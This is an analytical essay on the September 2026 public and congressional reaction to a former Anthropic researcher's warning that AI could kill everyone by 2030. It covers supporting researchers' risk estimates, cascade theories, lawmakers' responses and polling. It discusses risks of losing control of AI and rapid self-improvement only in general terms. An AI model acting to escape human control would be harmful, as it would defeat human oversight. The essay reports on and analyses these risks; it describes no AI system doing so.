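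Two colleagues backed Coxon the same night. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), wrote that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads research there on supervising AI systems, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. A third researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate" (Lichtenberg 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). Unlike Coxon, all three still worked at Anthropic, so their support made the warning harder to dismiss as a former employee's grievance.

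The next day, Paul Christiano joined the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. He will sit on its Safety and Security Committee, according to the OpenAI Foundation. Christiano once led alignment at OpenAI and had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and to become safe, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that he now saw a meaningful risk of permanently losing control of AI "in the very near term", which he put at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. Taken literally, that implies about 6% in each of the second and third years, if nothing has gone wrong by then. He said the figures expressed his beliefs and did not come from a model.

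A change of mind like Christiano's is better evidence than agreement from someone who has worried for a decade. But he based it on the speed of recent progress, the difficulty of alignment and public incidents, all of which other people can assess for themselves.

Coxon, Hubinger and Christiano made different claims. Coxon wrote that AI builders thought extinction was possible by 2030. Hubinger gave odds of extinction by 2036. Christiano gave odds of losing control by 2029 and wrote that most people could die after that. Someone who skimmed the news could easily merge these into a forecast that AI will kill everyone by 2030.

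*An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Coxon's post had 115 million views by 9 September and over 150 million by the next afternoon. The singer Sheryl Crow told her Instagram followers to take him seriously. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* put his audience at more than 100 million people, but X can count the same person more than once, so the real number was smaller. X shows the view count beneath each post, so anyone who read Coxon's warning could see that an enormous number of other people had come across it too.

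### Earlier warnings

Lichtenberg compares Coxon's resignation with earlier ones over safety.

| Who left, and when | What they said | Recorded reach |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, Google, May 2023 | General AI may be closer than he had thought, with a 10–20% chance of catastrophe | No comparable count |
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million views |
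| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | "The world is in peril" | About 1 million views in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | AI's builders believe it could kill everyone by 2030 | Over 150 million views in two days |

Seniority does not explain the difference, since Hinton is a Nobel laureate and Coxon was almost unknown. The wording might explain some of it. Lichtenberg calls Leike's post nearly identical to Coxon's, but the passage he quotes is a complaint about one company's priorities. Sharma's warning was broader but vaguer. Coxon said who might die and by when, and a colleague then gave a percentage.

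Three other explanations are that the post revealed agreement people had been hiding, that repetition made the claim seem plausible, and that the public was already upset about AI. They predict different things, though more than one may be right.

### Hidden agreement

If many lab employees were hiding the same fear, one person speaking out would make it safer for the rest to do the same. They would quickly voice opinions they already held, without needing new evidence. The first night fits this explanation well. Hubinger and Marks both study the subject professionally, and they replied within hours, before repetition could have persuaded them.

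But the fear was already public. Hinton, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei had all put the chance of some kind of disaster at 10% or more. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* describes a panic among millions of people who had just discovered that AI researchers routinely discuss such odds. Most of them were surprised because they hadn't been following the debate, not because they had mistaken the researchers' silence for confidence.

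It is harder to tell what happened in Congress. Bernie Sanders had clearly been worried before September, and Ted Lieu had signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reported that the reaction also drew in lawmakers who do not often argue forcefully about AI. They may have kept their worries to themselves until that week, or they may not have had any. ControlAI's meetings in Britain suggest that many politicians had none, but only an anonymous survey beforehand could have settled the question.

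### An availability cascade

The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described the availability cascade in 1999. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily it comes to mind, so a claim in the news seems plausible to more people, who repeat it and spread it further. Some also repeat it to protect their reputations, once doubting it aloud begins to look callous. As Lichtenberg points out, a cascade can amplify a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience does not make him more credible than Sharma or Hinton.

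An information cascade is a related process in which people sensibly copy each other. Suppose people announce in turn whether they think AI is dangerous. Each starts at 50% and has one private clue, which is right two times out of three. The first two both say it is dangerous. The third has a clue that it is safe, but there are two clues that it is dangerous, so she should put the chance of danger at 67% and agree with the others. Everyone after her does the same, whatever their own clue, so a thousand people may agree on the basis of two clues. If AI is safe, there is a one in nine chance that the first two clues are both wrong and everyone follows them.

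If a cascade occurred in September, many people should have come to believe in the danger without seeing new evidence. The post contained little new evidence. Forlini complains that Coxon released no emails, named no dangerous project and proposed no law. She quotes another reporter, Ian Krietzberg, who said that Coxon was not revealing non-public information about either company's practices. Attention then grew very quickly, as the theory would suggest. However, there is much less evidence that belief also grew, and some people spread the warning to attack it.

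Cascade theory also allows for chance to determine which warning spreads. A post may spread widely because of its timing or because the right accounts share it first, while an equally good one gets little attention. That could well have happened here, but this explanation is hard to test because it fits any set of warnings in which one did far better than the rest.

### A public ready to listen

If the last explanation is right, a warning should do badly in a calm period and well in an anxious one, whoever delivers it. Lichtenberg argues that this happened. Data centres were not a political issue when Hinton resigned in 2023, and there was almost no organised opposition to them when Leike resigned. Opinion turned against them in February and March 2026, around the time Sharma left Anthropic. Over the summer, the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both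 welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict it. By September, 64% of Americans thought that building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about electricity prices.

Anger about power bills can explain why people were willing to think badly of AI companies, but not why they would believe AI might kill them. The summer's incidents explain that belief better. In August, Engagious's focus groups found catastrophe plausible once they had heard about the Hugging Face breach. Coxon didn't post until a few weeks later, so his fame can't have influenced the result. Lambert compares the earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground. He thinks the breach and breakthroughs such as OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations had dried the ground by September.

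The July letter doesn't fit this explanation well. It appeared a week after OpenAI's disclosure, and its signatories were far better known than Coxon. It made news but caused far less alarm. Anxiety may have kept building during August, as more details of the incidents came out, and OpenAI's leaders gave their own warnings in early September. But the wording probably mattered too, because a request for "technical and governance tools" doesn't make people fear for their children.

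The public mood seems to best explain the timing, and hidden agreement seems to best explain why Coxon's colleagues replied so quickly. A cascade may explain how attention grew after that. One episode isn't enough to tell how much each factor contributed, but the next few resignations might be. If another little-known researcher posts a similar warning in 2027 and tens of millions see it, the public mood is probably the main cause. If it gets only a million views, novelty or luck probably helped Coxon more than it seemed at the time.

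### Do lab employees overstate the risk?

Lambert believes that Coxon was sincere and that a substantial group of lab employees, though perhaps not a majority, share his views. But Lambert thinks they are wrong about extinction, which he considers too unlikely to be worth discussing. He takes cyberattacks on infrastructure and biological risks much more seriously. In his experience, people at the labs, especially Anthropic, work with "a religious energy" that distorts their judgement.

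He also disputes their main argument, that AI will soon improve itself so fast that people lose control. He expects what he calls lossy self-improvement. He argues that models are already superhuman in parts of mathematics and software engineering but weak in intuition and creativity. People also have to decide which experiments to run and who gets the computing power, which slows the work down. He concedes that many of these researchers bet on AI early and have been right repeatedly, but says this does not make their next forecast right.

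His point about creativity may not last, given the results in mathematics that he himself mentions. His claim about the labs' atmosphere rests on his own encounters and those of friends who work elsewhere, and a group of outsiders can be insular too. The claim also fits Christiano poorly, since he had recently worked on AI standards for the US government rather than at a lab. But Christiano is much less certain than the headlines suggest. He thinks full automation of AI research could be several months to several years away, and he writes only that the resulting feedback *might* be strong enough to overcome shortages of computing power.

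They disagree mostly about how much faster AI research will go once AI does it. Measurements of how much AI is already speeding up the labs' work, such as METR's, can help settle that, but another resignation can't unless the person who resigns provides data.

### What Congress did

Within three days, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, asked for a special session on AI. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell".

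Much of what they proposed predated Coxon's post, though the post gave such bills a larger audience. Cruz said he was writing a bill on catastrophic risks with the Senate majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, but Thune had told Reuters in July that he had been working on it "for quite a while". Lieu already had a bill to require a human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems.

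House leaders hardly changed their plans. Solender reports that the House had four days in session left before the November elections, and that Speaker Mike Johnson planned to spend some of that time on a narrow bill on data centres. The bill would address the public's older complaint but not Coxon's. Johnson spoke of a "partnership" with AI companies (Gold and Wu, 2026, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*). Many Democrats said they would take up the issue in 2027 if they won a majority.

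The warning also put off at least one lawmaker, a senior Democrat on one committee, who told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that anyone who makes such extreme predictions "usually undermines their credibility". The same lawmaker still supported a select committee, so that other members' staff would not have to spend time learning about AI. This is only one person's reaction, but it suggests that a blunt warning can lose a listener's trust without losing their support for a modest proposal.

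People who agreed that AI was dangerous still disagreed about legislation. Gold and Wu report that OpenAI supported the bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups worried that the result would let the industry police itself. Sanders's private briefing and Kokotajlo's testimony followed later in September, but the talks had stalled by the end of the month.

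The House's AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which started on 19 November, is the clearest institutional change so far. It plans to have developers, independent experts and officials brief lawmakers, including those who don't sit on the relevant committees, according to Smalley. Its 26 founders make up 6% of the House. One co-chair, the Republican Nathaniel Moran, had already worked with Lieu on the kill-switch bill. The founders said they were responding to the summer's breaches, and Smalley does not mention Coxon. The caucus might therefore have formed without him, although the September alarm probably made recruiting members easier.

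### Polls before and after

In 2023, YouGov asked Americans about extinction. It asked a similar question in March 2026, reported in *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll from just before the summer's incidents. Two more polls came after Coxon's post. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) covers one by Politico, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the other.

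| Poll | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023 | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% |
| YouGov, March 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that *a technology* will do so | 41% |
| Jain, May–June 2026 | Human extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| Politico, September 2026 | At least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

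The pollsters in the table asked different questions, so their results don't show that the public suddenly became much more afraid. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 20% might call it moderate but not likely, and would then count among the 63% but not the 27%.

Two pollsters repeated an earlier question. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who said AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, which could easily be chance given the margin of error of 3 points. Quinnipiac University Poll found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. Neither question was about extinction, so belief in that danger may have risen more. But if there was a cascade of belief, it did not change general opinion of AI much.

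Voters' priorities may have changed more. In Jain's poll, 6% of voters named AI as one of their two top issues. By the November elections, more than half considered it a major issue, according to the new caucus's press release. These questions also differ, because Jain's poll limited voters to two issues, while a voter can consider any number of issues major.

Support for action depends on how the pollster describes it. Common Dreams reported a poll, released on 9 September, in which 68% of likely voters favoured the plan by Sanders and Greg Casar to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. The pollster must have interviewed most or all of them before Coxon's post could have had much effect. In a Politico poll the following week, 48% said AI was advanced enough to justify a pause (Landymore, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, 2026). When Quinnipiac University Poll offered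 four options, 30% wanted to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, and 47% wanted to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans preferred slowing AI to stopping it.

### What became common knowledge

Coxon's post and the replies to it made it common knowledge in Congress that some of the people who build AI say it could kill everyone. Dozens of members commented in public, and Sanders cited the resignation in a letter to his fellow senators, so even members who thought Coxon was wrong could assume that their colleagues knew what he had said. A month earlier, few members could have assumed that their colleagues knew of such warnings, although the 2023 statement had been public for three years.

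There is less agreement about whether those people mean what they say. In the Politico poll, 26% of Americans thought that AI leaders were warning about extinction as a marketing stunt. With that many doubters, the public as a whole can't have common p-belief in the warnings' sincerity with a high p. People who follow AI closely probably come much closer, since they know about the shares Coxon gave up and the colleagues who backed him.

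Even the warning is only partly common knowledge among ordinary Americans. About 69% told Reuters that they had followed news of AI companies calling for slower development and stronger safety standards, but they did not necessarily know what Hubinger said. The reported results don't cover what people thought their neighbours believed. But Forlini mentions an arts reporter who asked her in a group chat what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse". People who had never discussed the subject with each other were starting to, and many of them will learn what their friends think from these conversations.

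Lab employees know that several senior colleagues fear extinction and that everyone else has seen them say so. Hubinger wrote "we", but no vote or survey shows how many of Anthropic's staff he spoke for. Coxon urged lab researchers to "call for different conditions", but anyone considering this still has to guess how many others would join. They would learn more from a pledge that took effect only after a few hundred people had signed than from another warning.

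The claim that the danger is as great as Hubinger thinks did not become common knowledge anywhere. Lambert rejects it, and The Next Web reports that the Pentagon does too. But people can want action without accepting it. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People*, the computer scientist Cal Newport writes that he doesn't believe agents built on language models can become superintelligent, but he is furious that a company would build something its own staff consider so dangerous. He wants the labs to stop developing agents that have hacking tools and weak safeguards and run unsupervised for days, and he suggests that Congress might step in.

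Newport's remedy is narrower than the ban Sanders wants and different from Lieu's kill switch. Coxon did not propose a law, which made it easy for people with different views to agree with him. Hubinger, for example, could call him correct without endorsing a bill. The lack of a proposal also meant that lawmakers learned how many of their colleagues were alarmed but not what those colleagues would vote for. Johnson's lack of urgency was also public, so hesitant members could see that an AI safety bill was unlikely to reach the floor soon, whoever supported it.
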